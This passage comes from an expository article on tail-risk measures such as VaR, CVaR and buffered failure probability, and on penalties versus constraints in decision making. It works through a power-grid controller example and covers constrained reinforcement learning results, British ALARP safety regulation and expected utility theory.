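B's collapse fills only a tenth of the worst 1 percent of outcomes. The other nine tenths have no loss, so B's CVaR is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. Many textbooks instead define CVaR as the average of losses beyond VaR, which for B would be 5,000. If the average also includes losses equal to VaR, which is zero here, it covers every outcome and gives 5. These definitions agree when losses vary smoothly but can differ when the distribution has jumps, as it does for all three edits. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) proves that the average over exactly the worst fraction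 q behaves consistently for any distribution, while the other definitions can fail to. Acerbi and Tasche call this average "expected shortfall", and engineers sometimes call it the superquantile.

The most cautious measure is the worst case, the largest loss that has any probability at all:

max(L)

The worst-case loss is 200 for A, 5,000 for B and 20 for C. This measure ignores probability, so B's score would stay the same even if its collapse were a million times rarer. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car designed only to avoid crashing would stay in the garage. The measure also does little to distinguish real options when analysts are thorough, because almost any version of a grid controller, including the current one, could conceivably contribute to a collapse.

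| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Mean plus variance (β = 1) | 398 | 24,980 | 20 |
| Exponential risk (θ = 0.01) | 6.2 | 4,309 | 1.1 |
| VaR (q = 1%) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| CVaR (q = 1%) | 200 | 500 | 20 |
| Worst case | 200 | 5,000 | 20 |

Every measure except VaR ranks B worst and C best, but the gap between B and A varies widely. B is two and a half times as bad as A by expected loss and about 700 times as bad by exponential risk.

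Such disagreements can disappear when losses follow a normal distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, consider an investor who wants the least risky portfolio that meets a required average return. They prove that if losses are normal and the return requirement is a binding constraint, the same portfolio minimises variance, VaR and CVaR. This helps to explain how finance could rely on variance for so long. The result does not cover a loss that is nearly always zero and occasionally 5,000, because the distribution of such a loss is very far from normal.

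### Six axioms for a risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone try to narrow the choice by asking what any sensible measure must do. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that lets a robot operate only after its owner has deposited enough money to cover any costs the robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk, and all costs are in money so that the deposit has a definite meaning. A relaxed agency might require the expected cost and a very strict one the worst-case cost, but they think both should obey six axioms.

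**Monotonicity** requires that if one robot costs at least as much as another in every possible situation, its deposit must be at least as large. Mean plus variance violates this axiom, as the coin example shows.

**Translation invariance** means that a guaranteed extra cost, such as a licence fee of 50, raises the deposit by exactly 50. Mean plus variance has this property, because the fee raises the mean by 50 and does not change the variance, although Majumdar and Pavone list it as another property that mean plus variance lacks.

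**Positive homogeneity** means that if every loss doubles, the deposit doubles. Majumdar and Pavone justify this as a change of units, like converting dollars into cents. Exponential risk violates it, because doubling A's loss to 400 raises its score from 6.2 to 42.9. If a blackout that lasts twice as long does more than twice the harm, L should already include the extra harm.

**Subadditivity.** The deposit for two robots together must not exceed the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other fails. VaR violates this axiom. Suppose two regions install edit A and their failures are independent. Each has a VaR of zero at the 1 percent level, so an agency that used VaR would ask for no deposit from either. But the chance of at least one blackout is 1.99 percent, so the VaR of the two together is 200. An owner could avoid the deposit by registering the two grids separately.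 The CVaR of the pair is 202, well below the 400 they would deposit separately under CVaR.

**Comonotone additivity.** When two costs always rise and fall together, the CVaR of their total equals the sum of their CVaRs. If the same input makes edit A fail in both regions, the joint CVaR is 400, the sum of the two regional values. This case is more realistic for software, because identical copies tend to fail under identical conditions.

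Under **law invariance**, two robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit, whatever situations the costs arise in. If sun and rain are equally likely, a robot that costs 1 in sun and 10 in rain is as risky as one that costs 10 in sun and 1 in rain. An analyst who thinks a failure in a storm is worse, because repair crews are busy, must include that difference in the costs.

Expected loss, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six axioms. VaR fails only subadditivity, while exponential risk fails positive homogeneity and both axioms about combining costs. Finance theorists call a measure coherent if it satisfies the first four axioms. This idea has influenced regulation. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

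The two axioms about combining costs are the most open to dispute. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that they fit low-level control. A humanoid robot might be penalized separately for leaning and for looking away from its target, but it cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what "separate deposits" would mean. Many edits to a grid controller raise the same problem. The axioms make good sense, however, for deciding whether to install an edit in one region or several.

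The axioms also don't settle how cautious to be, because both expected loss and the worst case satisfy them. But Majumdar and Pavone quote a theorem that every measure satisfying all six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of q. Anyone who accepts the axioms therefore has to decide only how much weight to put on each part of the tail.

### CVaR as a reserve and as an adversary

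The definition of CVaR suggests that one must first find VaR and then average the losses beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that does both at once:

CVaR_q(L) = min over c of { c + (1/q) · E[max(L − c, 0)] }

One can think of c as money set aside in advance. Any loss beyond this reserve costs the owner 1/q per unit, or 100 per unit when q is 1 percent. A larger reserve costs more up front but reduces the expected charge for losses beyond it. CVaR is the lowest expected total of the reserve and this charge, and VaR is the smallest reserve that achieves it.

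For edit C, with a reserve c of up to 20, the total is c + 100 × 0.05 × (20 − c) = 100 − 4c. This falls as c grows, so the best reserve is 20, which gives a total of 20. For edit B, the total is c + 100 × 0.001 × (5,000 − c) = 500 + 0.9c. This rises with c, so the best reserve is zero, which gives a total of 500. For edit A, every reserve from 0 to 200 gives a total of 200. The smallest of these, zero, is A's VaR.

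The formula made CVaR practical. It is convex, or bowl-shaped, as a function of c, so a downhill search will not get stuck in a false minimum. If the probabilities are unknown but a simulator can produce sample losses, an average over the samples replaces the expectation. For an investment portfolio, the problem then becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The original proof assumed that the loss distribution had no jumps. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the approach to distributions made up of separate scenarios, like those of the grid edits.

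Another way to read CVaR is as an expected loss under altered probabilities. Imagine an adversary who wants to make an edit look as bad as possible and may change the probability of each outcome, subject to two conditions: the new probabilities must add up to 1, and none may be more than 1/q times the original. In symbols,

CVaR_q(L) = max over w of Σ w_i · ℓ_i, where 0 ≤ w_i ≤ p_i/q and Σ w_i = 1

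Here p_i is the original probability of outcome i, ℓ_i is its loss and w_i is the probability that the adversary assigns to it. Every coherent measure can be described this way, with the adversary choosing from some fixed set of probabilities. For CVaR, the adversary can multiply each original probability by at most 1/q. When q is 1 percent, that limit is 100, which is enough to make A's blackout and C's outage certain, so A's CVaR is 200 and C's is 20. The probability of B's collapse rises only from 0.1 to 10 percent, so B's CVaR is 500.

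This reading matters when the probabilities are in doubt. If the operators believe that their estimate of the probability of B's collapse could be too low by at most a factor of 100, then 500 is an upper limit on B's true expected loss. This limit accounts only for outcomes that the analyst has listed, because a failure mode that nobody thought of has a probability of zero in the model, and multiplying it by 100 leaves it at zero.

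### Buffered failure probability

Structural engineers have traditionally computed a structure's failure probability, P[g > 0], where the quantity g is positive when a limit is violated, for instance when the load on a beam exceeds its strength. Rockafellar and Royset (2010), in *On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures*, object that this measure counts a slight violation the same as a catastrophic one.

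In their example, a structure must carry a load of 100, and engineers can choose between two designs, both with an average strength of 150. The first design's strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. The second's has a triangular distribution with a minimum of 98.4. Each design fails with a probability of 0.000429, but the second falls short by at most 1.6 units, while the first falls short by more than 2 units in well over half of its failures. The failure probability does not measure this difference in severity.

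Rockafellar and Royset's alternative is the buffered failure probability, the value of q for which

CVaR_q(g) = 0

The buffered probability of failure is the total probability of the group of worst outcomes whose average equals the limit. This group contains all the failures, plus a buffer of enough near-failures to bring the average down to the limit. The further the failures exceed the limit, the more near-failures are needed. The buffered probability is 0.00113 for the first design and 0.000965 for the second, so by this measure the second design is slightly safer.

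The difference is much larger for the grid. Suppose the region can absorb a loss of 50 from its emergency funds, so that g = L − 50. The ordinary failure probability is 1 percent for A and 0.1 percent for B, so A looks ten times as dangerous. The worst 4 percent of A's outcomes have an average loss of 50, and so do the worst 10 percent of B's. The buffered probabilities are therefore 4 and 10 percent, and by that measure B is the more dangerous edit. C's loss never reaches 50, so both of its probabilities are zero.

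The buffered probability is never lower than the ordinary failure probability, so a structure that meets a limit on the first also meets the same limit on the second. For example, if g is normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the failure probability is 16 percent and the buffered probability is 38 percent. The engineer may therefore have to pay for extra strength to meet the buffered limit, but a computer can solve the design problem more reliably. Requiring the buffered probability to be at most q is the same as requiring CVaR_q(g) to be at most zero, so the minimisation formula applies. With a limit on the ordinary failure probability, an optimiser can get stuck at a design that is better than similar designs but not the best overall.

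### The choice of q

CVaR equals the expected loss when q is 100 percent and approaches the worst-case loss as q shrinks towards zero. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) uses q to set the level of risk aversion, but also shows that a decision maker that applies the same q at every stage may abandon its plan halfway through. The table below gives VaR and CVaR for the three edits at several values of q.

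| q | VaR: A, B, C | CVaR: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0, 0, 0 | 20, 50, 10 |
| 5% | 0, 0, 0 | 40, 100, 20 |
| 1% | 0, 0, 20 | 200, 500, 20 |
| 0.5% | 200, 0, 20 | 200, 1,000, 20 |
| 0.05% | 200, 5,000, 20 | 200, 5,000, 20 |

Under VaR, the riskiest edit is C at 1 percent, A at 0.5 percent and B at 0.05 percent. Under CVaR, B is the riskiest at every q, followed by A and then C. This consistent order depends on the particular numbers in the example. If C's outage caused a loss of 150 instead of 20, its CVaR would be higher than B's at 5 percent (150 against 100) and lower at 1 percent (150 against 500).

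Even when the order of the tail losses is stable, q can change which edit the risk-adjusted objective favours. With a penalty weight of 0.05 and q = 5 percent, A scores 8 − 0.05 × 40 = 6 and C scores 4 − 0.05 × 20 = 3, so the objective favours A. At q = 1 percent, A's score falls to −2 while C's remains 3. The scores are equal at q = 2 percent, and C scores higher below that. The operators' choice of q can therefore decide between the two edits, and they should know this before they settle on a round number out of habit.

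CVaR also hides differences within the tail, because it averages the worst outcomes just as expected loss averages all outcomes. With q at 1 percent, B has a CVaR of 500, and so does an edit with a 1 percent chance of losing 500 or one with a 0.01 percent chance of losing 50,000. Yet a loss of 500 might mean an expensive repair, and a loss of 50,000 the end of the grid company. When a failure is rarer than q, it contributes its expected loss divided by q, so CVaR only gives that expected loss a larger multiplier. At q = 5 percent or more, this is true of all three grid edits, and the "tail" penalty just counts their expected losses again.

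CVaR with a smaller q covers rarer losses, but it relies on estimates of events that tests almost never produce. Sarykalin and colleagues suggest mixing CVaRs at several levels to give different parts of the distribution different weights. An equal mix of 1 percent and 0.1 percent distinguishes B, at 2,750, from the edit with a 1 percent chance of losing 500, at 500. It doesn't distinguish B from the edit that might lose 50,000, which also gets 2,750, because neither failure is more frequent than the smaller q. An operator who fears a ruinous loss with a chance of one in ten thousand has to extend the mix to that level or separately limit the probability of ruin.

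## Penalty, constraint or strict priority: joining gain and tail loss

The risk-adjusted objective uses a penalty, while a limit on the probability of ruin is a constraint. A penalty subtracts tail loss from the gain at a fixed rate, so a large enough gain can always make up for it. A constraint rejects every candidate that exceeds a limit, whatever its gain, and ignores differences in risk below that limit. Strict priority selects the safest candidate and uses gain only to break ties. With the same figures for the grid, these rules can lead the operators to choose A, B, C or no edit.

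### The rules applied to the three edits

If the operators ignore the tail and maximise expected net value, they install A, which is worth 8 units. With the penalty, and CVaR at 1 percent, the scores are:

- A: 8 − 200λ
- B: 7 − 500λ
- C: 4 − 20λ
- Keep: 0

A and C tie where 8 − 200λ = 4 − 20λ, at a λ of about 0.022, and C's score falls to zero at λ = 0.2. So A scores highest below 0.022, C scores highest between 0.022 and 0.2, and above 0.2 the operators keep the incumbent. B never scores highest, because A has a higher net value and a lower tail loss. The upper end of C's range is nine times its lower end, so operators who disagree a good deal about λ may still agree on the edit.

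A chance constraint limits the probability that the loss reaches a stated level, for example

P[L ≥ 100] ≤ 0.5%

A fails this test because it loses 200 with a probability of 1 percent. B passes because its collapse has a probability of only 0.1 percent, and C passes because it never loses as much as 100. B has a higher net value than C, so the operators install the edit with the worst catastrophe. This happens because the constraint limits how often the loss reaches 100, but not how far it exceeds 100. Tightening the limit can even make matters worse. At a limit of 1 percent, the operators choose A, but at 0.5 percent they switch to B, whose worst loss is 25 times as large. B fails only when the limit is below 0.1 percent. Setting separate limits for separate severities solves the problem. For example, a second condition that P[L ≥ 1,000] be at most 0.01 percent excludes B. Frequency-fatality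 curves set such limits for accidents of every size.

A cap on tail loss accounts for severity directly. If CVaR at 1 percent may not exceed 100, the cap rules out A (200) and B (500), and the operators install C.

Strict priority for safety keeps the incumbent, whose tail loss is zero in this example. If the incumbent's tail loss were 25, C would replace it. But an edit with a tail loss of 19.9 and no gain would then beat C, even though nobody can estimate tail losses to within a tenth of a unit. An operator could reasonably respond by treating all tail losses below some level as equally good, which turns strict priority back into a constraint.

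| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest expected net value | A |
| Penalty, λ below 0.022 | A |
| Penalty, λ from 0.022 to 0.2 | C |
| Penalty, λ above 0.2 | Keep |
| At most 0.5% chance of losing 100 or more | B |
| CVaR of at most 100 | C |
| Strict priority for low tail loss | Keep |

The cap rejects an edit with a tail loss of 101 even if its gain is 1,000, and it gives no credit for lowering tail loss from 99 to zero. The penalty avoids this abrupt cutoff, but it allows a large enough gain to offset any tail loss. At λ = 0.05, C scores 3 and B scores −18. If B's gain rose from 12 to above 33, B would score higher than C, and the operators would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collapse in exchange for better daily performance. That is a fault if no gain could justify such a risk, as people who run power grids may well believe.

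### Constrained decision processes and the price of a limit

With three edits, the operators can check each one against a limit by hand. A system that trains a new controller has to search through an enormous number of possible settings, and it needs a rule that tells it in which direction to move. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, the usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the states the system can be in, the actions it can take, the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action, a reward and a cost for each step, and a budget d for the total cost of an episode. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The task is to

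maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward of an episode and J_C the expected total cost. For the grid, an episode might be one day, the reward the fuel saved, and the cost the number of household-hours without power.

Most algorithms handle the constraint by way of the Lagrangian, which moves it into the objective:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

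One can read λ, the multiplier, as a fine for each unit of cost over the budget. For a fixed λ this is the same as a penalty. The difference is that the algorithm adjusts λ as it learns:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d))

with a small step size η. The fine rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. If all goes well, λ settles where the policy just meets the budget, or at zero if the policy would have met it anyway.

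At that point λ is the shadow price of the constraint, roughly the extra reward that one more unit of budget would bring. For the grid edits, raising the cap on tail loss from 0 to 20 lets the operators move from the incumbent to C, which gains 4 units of net value, or 4/20 = 0.2 per unit of tail loss. Raising it from 20 to 200 lets them move from C to A, which gains another 4 units, or 4/180 ≈ 0.022 per unit. The best option under the penalty changes at exactly these values of λ. An operator who finds it hard to say what λ should be can start from a cap, work out the λ it implies, and ask whether that value is sensible. A cap of 100, for example, means giving up 4 units of net value, half of what A offers, to avoid 180 units of tail loss.

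### Candidates that no penalty selects

This correspondence between caps and penalties does not always hold. Suppose an engineer proposes a fourth edit, D, with an expected net value of 5 and a tail loss of 100. It just meets the cap of 100 and is worth more than C, so the cap selects it. Under the penalty it scores 5 − 100λ. A beats it whenever λ is below 0.03, and C beats it whenever λ is above 0.0125. Together these ranges cover every λ, so no penalty weight selects D.

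On a graph of net value against tail loss, D lies below the straight line from C to A. At a tail loss of 100, that line is at about 5.8, and D would need a higher net value than this to win at some λ. In *Position*, a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) state the general rule that a weighted sum can reach only those points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, the outline of a string stretched tightly around the curve. If the objective and constraint are both convex, the whole curve lies on the envelope and the right weight finds the constrained solution, but neural network training is rarely convex.

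Their example is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) being at most 0.5. The best permitted point is x = π/6, where sin(x) is exactly 0.5 and cos(x) is about 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos(x) + c·sin(x). For any c below 1, its solution is π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and the condition fails. For any c above 1, its solution is 0, where sin(x) is 0 and the condition holds, but cos(x) is 1, its worst possible value. Setting c to the theoretically correct multiplier, about 0.58, still gives π/2.

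Adjusting λ automatically does not necessarily help. Suppose a program applies the update rule to the four edits with a cap of 100 and a step size of 0.0001. It starts at λ = 0 and selects A, which is 100 over the cap, so λ rises by 0.01. After two more rounds λ reaches 0.03 and the program selects C. C is 80 under the cap, so λ falls by 0.008 and the program soon returns to A. It keeps switching between A and C and never selects D. The average tail loss is exactly 100, so the program meets the cap on average, but it exceeds the cap in the four rounds out of nine when it selects A.

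A lottery between A and C with the same odds would give an expected net value of 5.8, more than D's, and a tail loss of 100 when calculated before the draw. Some theorists would consider this the better solution. The operators of a single grid have less reason to, because in four draws out of nine they would run A, with a tail loss of 200. For a short list of candidates, it is simpler to discard those over the cap and take the best of the rest. In continuous problems, damping can stop the oscillation. Ramirez and colleagues report that a Lagrangian method found the right answer to the cosine problem at every limit they tried, provided the rule for updating λ included strong enough damping.

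Their practical objection to fixed penalties is that tuning them takes repeated training runs. In one replicated experiment, at least half of a neural network's weights had to be zero. Finding a penalty that achieved this without overshooting took seven complete training runs, whereas a constrained method can solve the problem in one. They also argue that constraints improve accountability. An inspector can check a publicly stated limit of 0.5 percent, and anyone who relaxes it has to change the number. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes safety, but it looks like routine tuning.

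This argument applies to requirements that nobody may trade away. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty may suit a soft preference better, and that a constraint met on training data need not hold on new data. For the grid, a local outage is a nuisance that operators can weigh against gain, so a penalty handles it well, but a collapse is a better candidate for a limit.

### As low as reasonably practicable

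British safety regulation uses both. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risks, explains its approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), starting with the weaknesses of simpler rules. A fixed limit on everyone's risk can force decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, with costs out of proportion to the benefit. Comparing only costs and benefits sets no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear. Requiring the best available technology would mean that a furniture workshop had to be as clean as a medicines factory.

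HSE therefore divides risks into three regions. A chance of death above one in 1,000 a year for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below one in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable, and regulators would not usually ask for further reductions. Between these levels, people may tolerate the risk in exchange for the benefits, provided it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

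The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may omit the precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". This is a cost-benefit test weighted in favour of the precaution. Suppose a hundred workers each face a one in 10,000 chance of death a year, and a machine guard that lasts 20 years would halve it. The guard would prevent 0.1 deaths on average. At the value HSE used in 2001, about £1 million for each death prevented, that is worth £100,000. If the guard costs £200,000, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects it. Under the ALARP rule, the owner must install it unless a ratio of two to one counts as gross disproportion.

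The judgment doesn't define "gross" numerically, which leaves room for dispute. But according to another passage that HSE quotes, cost should have less weight when the risk is greater, so the ratio an owner must accept rises with the danger. The owner also has to prove that a precaution is not worth taking.

In the grid example, the test applies to precautions as well as to the edits themselves. Restoring the old software within five hours would cut A's blackout loss to 50. Suppose this requires a standby team that costs 4 units. The team saves only 1.5 units of expected loss, so A's net value falls from 8 to 5.5, and operators who maximised net value would not hire it. The cost is 2.7 times the benefit. If that disproportion is not gross, the operators must pay for the team. With the team, A has a tail loss of 50, which meets the cap of 100, and is worth more than either C or D. Operators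 who considered only the edits as first proposed would therefore have missed the best permitted option.

B would probably exceed HSE's upper limit. If its collapse killed 50 people, a 0.1 percent chance in a single month would already be five times the yearly limit of one in 5,000. HSE designed that criterion for major industrial sites, so it is only an analogy for a grid controller.

Limits of this kind are mostly a backstop. HSE says that its limits on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, far below the limit of one in 1,000. In most industries, nearly all decisions depend on the weighted trade-off, and the limit matters only for the exceptional activity whose benefits would otherwise seem to justify any risk.

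The test also applies to the people at greatest risk, not just to an average. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, adds that if a precaution shifts risk to other people, the added risk counts against its benefit. An edit that prevents city blackouts by cutting off villages first could lower the total loss L and still fail the test for this reason. The general rule has changed little over the years, and in 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

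ALARP has a weakness here because a multiplier on expected loss gives the same extra weight to a thousand small outages as to one collapse with the same total loss. An operator who wants to weight the collapse more heavily, beyond its full estimated harm, must let the multiplier rise with severity or add a term such as λ · CVaR_q(L). Either change leaves the upper limit in place.

### Policies that meet the average and fail in the tail

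A standard constrained Markov decision process limits average cost, so it does not directly limit the tail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) illustrates this with a budget of 25 and a policy whose cost is 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest. The average cost is 10, well within budget, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget.

To see how common this is, they tested five standard algorithms in simulated navigation tasks. A robot moves towards goals among hazards, and each violation at each time step adds one unit of cost. The budget was 25 for an episode of up to 1,000 steps. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst, which is CVaR at 10 percent. They ran all five algorithms on the easiest task, with these results:

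| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

Across all three tasks, tail costs were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The five algorithms were designed to keep average cost within the budget, which is easier than controlling the tail, but only CPO did so, and it earned very little reward in the process.

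Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints. One trained the robot to predict whether it could still avoid a violation and to maximise reward only when it predicted that it could. Another told the robot how much of its budget was left and penalised it once the budget ran out. A third raised the multiplier λ in response to the worst recent episodes instead of the average one. The last estimated the distribution of future costs for each action and penalised its upper tail. In the navigation task with many hazards, all four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the robots gave up the task and reward fell towards zero, but tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose.

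Results were very different in simulated locomotion, where a legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, combines a penalty on predicted tail cost with optimistic exploration during training. On one task, HalfCheetah, its tail cost was zero and its reward was 2,868. SAC-Lagrangian averaged a slightly higher reward, 3,255, but its tail cost was 597. OQ-SAC stayed within the tail budget in every training run on three of the four locomotion tasks, and in four of five runs on the other. It exceeded the budget in every run on four navigation tasks.

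The features of OQ-SAC do not explain its success. Versions that penalised average cost or left out optimistic exploration also stayed within the tail budget on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested them. Some ordinary Lagrangian methods also succeeded when trained with a budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25, although each of those results comes from a single run.

Their explanation is that a method can control tail cost only if the system can reliably behave in a way that is both safe and rewarding. A running robot can slow down a little and still earn most of its reward. In one navigation task, however, only 7 percent of episodes were within budget, and in another the safe episodes earned almost nothing. The results of adding hazards to a single task were consistent with this explanation. With one, four and eight hazards, reward stayed near 27 while tail cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177.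 With sixteen, reward fell to 7 and tail cost reached 397. A run with two hazards did not fit the pattern. Although 94 percent of its episodes were within budget, its tail cost was 116 because the few episodes over budget had such high costs.

There is little evidence for this explanation. Every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so another difference between the two could be responsible, and the hazard comparison used only one training run per setting. Still, the explanation fits how constraints work, since a limit selects among the available options and cannot create a good one. If all the grid edits exceed the cap, the operators can keep the incumbent. But a training run always ends with some policy, which may be neither useful nor safe, so someone has to check the finished policy against the limit again before it replaces the old one.

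### Training against the tail

Chance constraints are particularly hard to train against. If a policy may exceed its cost limit in at most 2 percent of episodes, a batch of 100 episodes contains about two violations, and the algorithm has to learn from those two. CVaR at 2 percent has the same difficulty because it depends on the same few episodes. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, propose a method they call Canary, which uses all the episodes. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the tail of any distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

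P[L ≥ ℓ] ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), for ℓ above μ

If the right-hand side is at most 2 percent, the true probability is too. A tighter bound would require assumptions about the distribution beyond its mean and variance.

For the grid, the crude Cantelli bound leads to a more cautious choice than the exact probability. It puts the probability of a loss of at least 100 at no more than 4 percent for A, 73 percent for B and 0.2 percent for C, while the true probabilities are 1 percent, 0.1 percent and zero. With a limit of 0.5 percent, only C passes under the bound. B passed the exact chance constraint, which doesn't account for the size of the collapse, but it fails here because a possible loss of 5,000 makes its variance huge.

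Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with four other methods on three simulated tasks, with a 2 percent limit and 30 training runs each. The closest rival, CVaR-CPO, constrains CVaR, while PPO has no constraint.

| Task | Violations: Canary, CVaR-CPO | Runs within the limit: Canary, CVaR-CPO | Reward: Canary, CVaR-CPO, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt (running on a limited battery) | 0.2%, 3.8% | 100%, 0% | 81, 123, 1,321 |
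| PointGoal (navigation among hazards) | 1.1%, 1.5% | 87%, 87% | 4.0, 6.4, 69 |
| IcyLake (crossing a small grid) | 1.6%, 2.0% | 87%, 53% | 0.67, 0.93, 1.0 |

Canary had the fewest violations on every task, though on PointGoal it was no more reliable than CVaR-CPO across training runs. It earned only about 6 percent of the unconstrained reward on EcoAnt and PointGoal. Part of that loss is unavoidable, since PPO broke the cost limit in more than half of its episodes on both tasks. But Canary also earned less than CVaR-CPO on every task, because the Cantelli bound rules out some policies that would have met the limit.

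Some earlier methods assume that costs follow a normal distribution, which allows a less cautious bound. Tangri and Calliess checked this assumption against their own results and found that, on EcoAnt, a normal distribution with the observed mean and variance would have underestimated the probability of a violation by a factor of about two million.

Canary's stability also depends on losses that occur in most episodes, such as battery use. Edit B causes no loss 99.9 percent of the time, so there is a 61 percent chance that 500 test runs would include no collapse. The estimated mean and variance of the loss would then be zero, as would the Cantelli bound, and B would pass.

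*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) addresses tail loss by estimating uncertainty about future costs. It trains five separate networks to predict these costs, each on a different random selection of the data, and gives the policy an extra penalty where their predictions disagree. Disagreement is meant to mark situations the training data barely covered, where rare costs may have been missed. When Hou and colleagues removed one region of the data, disagreement there rose more than when they removed the same amount of data at random.

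The experiments compared BCPPO with six other methods on five tasks, in 175 training runs in total. No other method had both a higher average reward and a lower average tail cost than BCPPO on any task. This is a modest result, because a method can achieve it by being very cautious. On Hopper, a hopping robot, BCPPO's reward was 773, against 3,498 for PPO-Lagrangian, and its tail cost was about an eighth as large. The experiments also used only 20 test episodes for each policy, so the "worst 5 percent" was a single episode. In 18 of the 175 runs, the final policy met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail, which is further evidence that average and tail compliance can differ, but also that they usually agree.

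BCPPO multiplies the disagreement penalty by the same λ that enforces the limit on average cost. When average cost is well below the limit, λ falls to zero and so does the penalty. A policy with a low average cost and a severe tail therefore gets no correction, although this is the case where tail control matters most. On one task, λ was above zero in only 0.1 percent of the recorded updates, so the penalty can explain little of the result there. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a separate constraint that stays active when λ is zero.

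A more elaborate constrained method can violate its constraint more often than a simple one. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trained software agents to defend a simulated computer network, with a budget of 50 for actions that take machines offline. Agents that learned from reward alone exceeded the budget in every episode. A plain Lagrangian version exceeded it in 0.3 percent of episodes, and a version with a CVaR term and several other additions exceeded it in 13.8 percent. Because Silva added these components together, the comparison cannot show whether the CVaR term caused the increase.

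## Whether expected utility already contains the penalty

Penalties, caps and strict priorities all give a large loss more weight than its size multiplied by its probability. Many decision theorists think this is unnecessary, because the utility assigned to a disaster should already reflect how severe it is. If they are right, the term λ · CVaR_q(L) either repeats what the utility function already contains or makes the system's choices inconsistent. Their view rests on expected utility theory, which Briggs (2015), in a review of Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, calls the "reigning orthodoxy" among decision theorists.

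### The argument from four axioms

The usual argument starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* appeared in 1944. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities, and it assumes four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
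- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, if both lotteries give Z otherwise.

An agent that satisfies all four acts as if it gave each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and maximised the expected value Σ p_i · u(x_i).

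The proof starts by assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Continuity implies that each outcome in between is as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Independence implies that replacing every outcome in a larger lottery with its equivalent makes the whole neither better nor worse. This leaves a single lottery between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best is Σ p_i · u(x_i). The agent prefers lotteries in which this chance is higher.

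The grid's operators can use the same procedure to state how severe a collapse would be. They can ask what chance of a collapse (a loss of 5,000) would be as bad as a certain regional blackout (a loss of 200). If they weigh losses in proportion to their size, the answer is 4 percent. If they answer 0.8 percent, they consider a collapse as bad as 125 blackouts, and the utility function should reflect this.

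Once the utility function includes the harm from catastrophic failure, a separate term for tail risk seems unnecessary. If the term changes no choice, it is redundant. If it changes a choice because the utility function understated some harm, the operators should correct the utility function. Otherwise, the term produces preferences that no utility function can represent, and those preferences violate at least one axiom of expected utility theory.

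For the three edits, a steeper utility function does much of what the penalty was meant to do. If the operators subtract 0.001 · L² as extra disutility, the objective becomes

E[G − L − 0.001 · L²]

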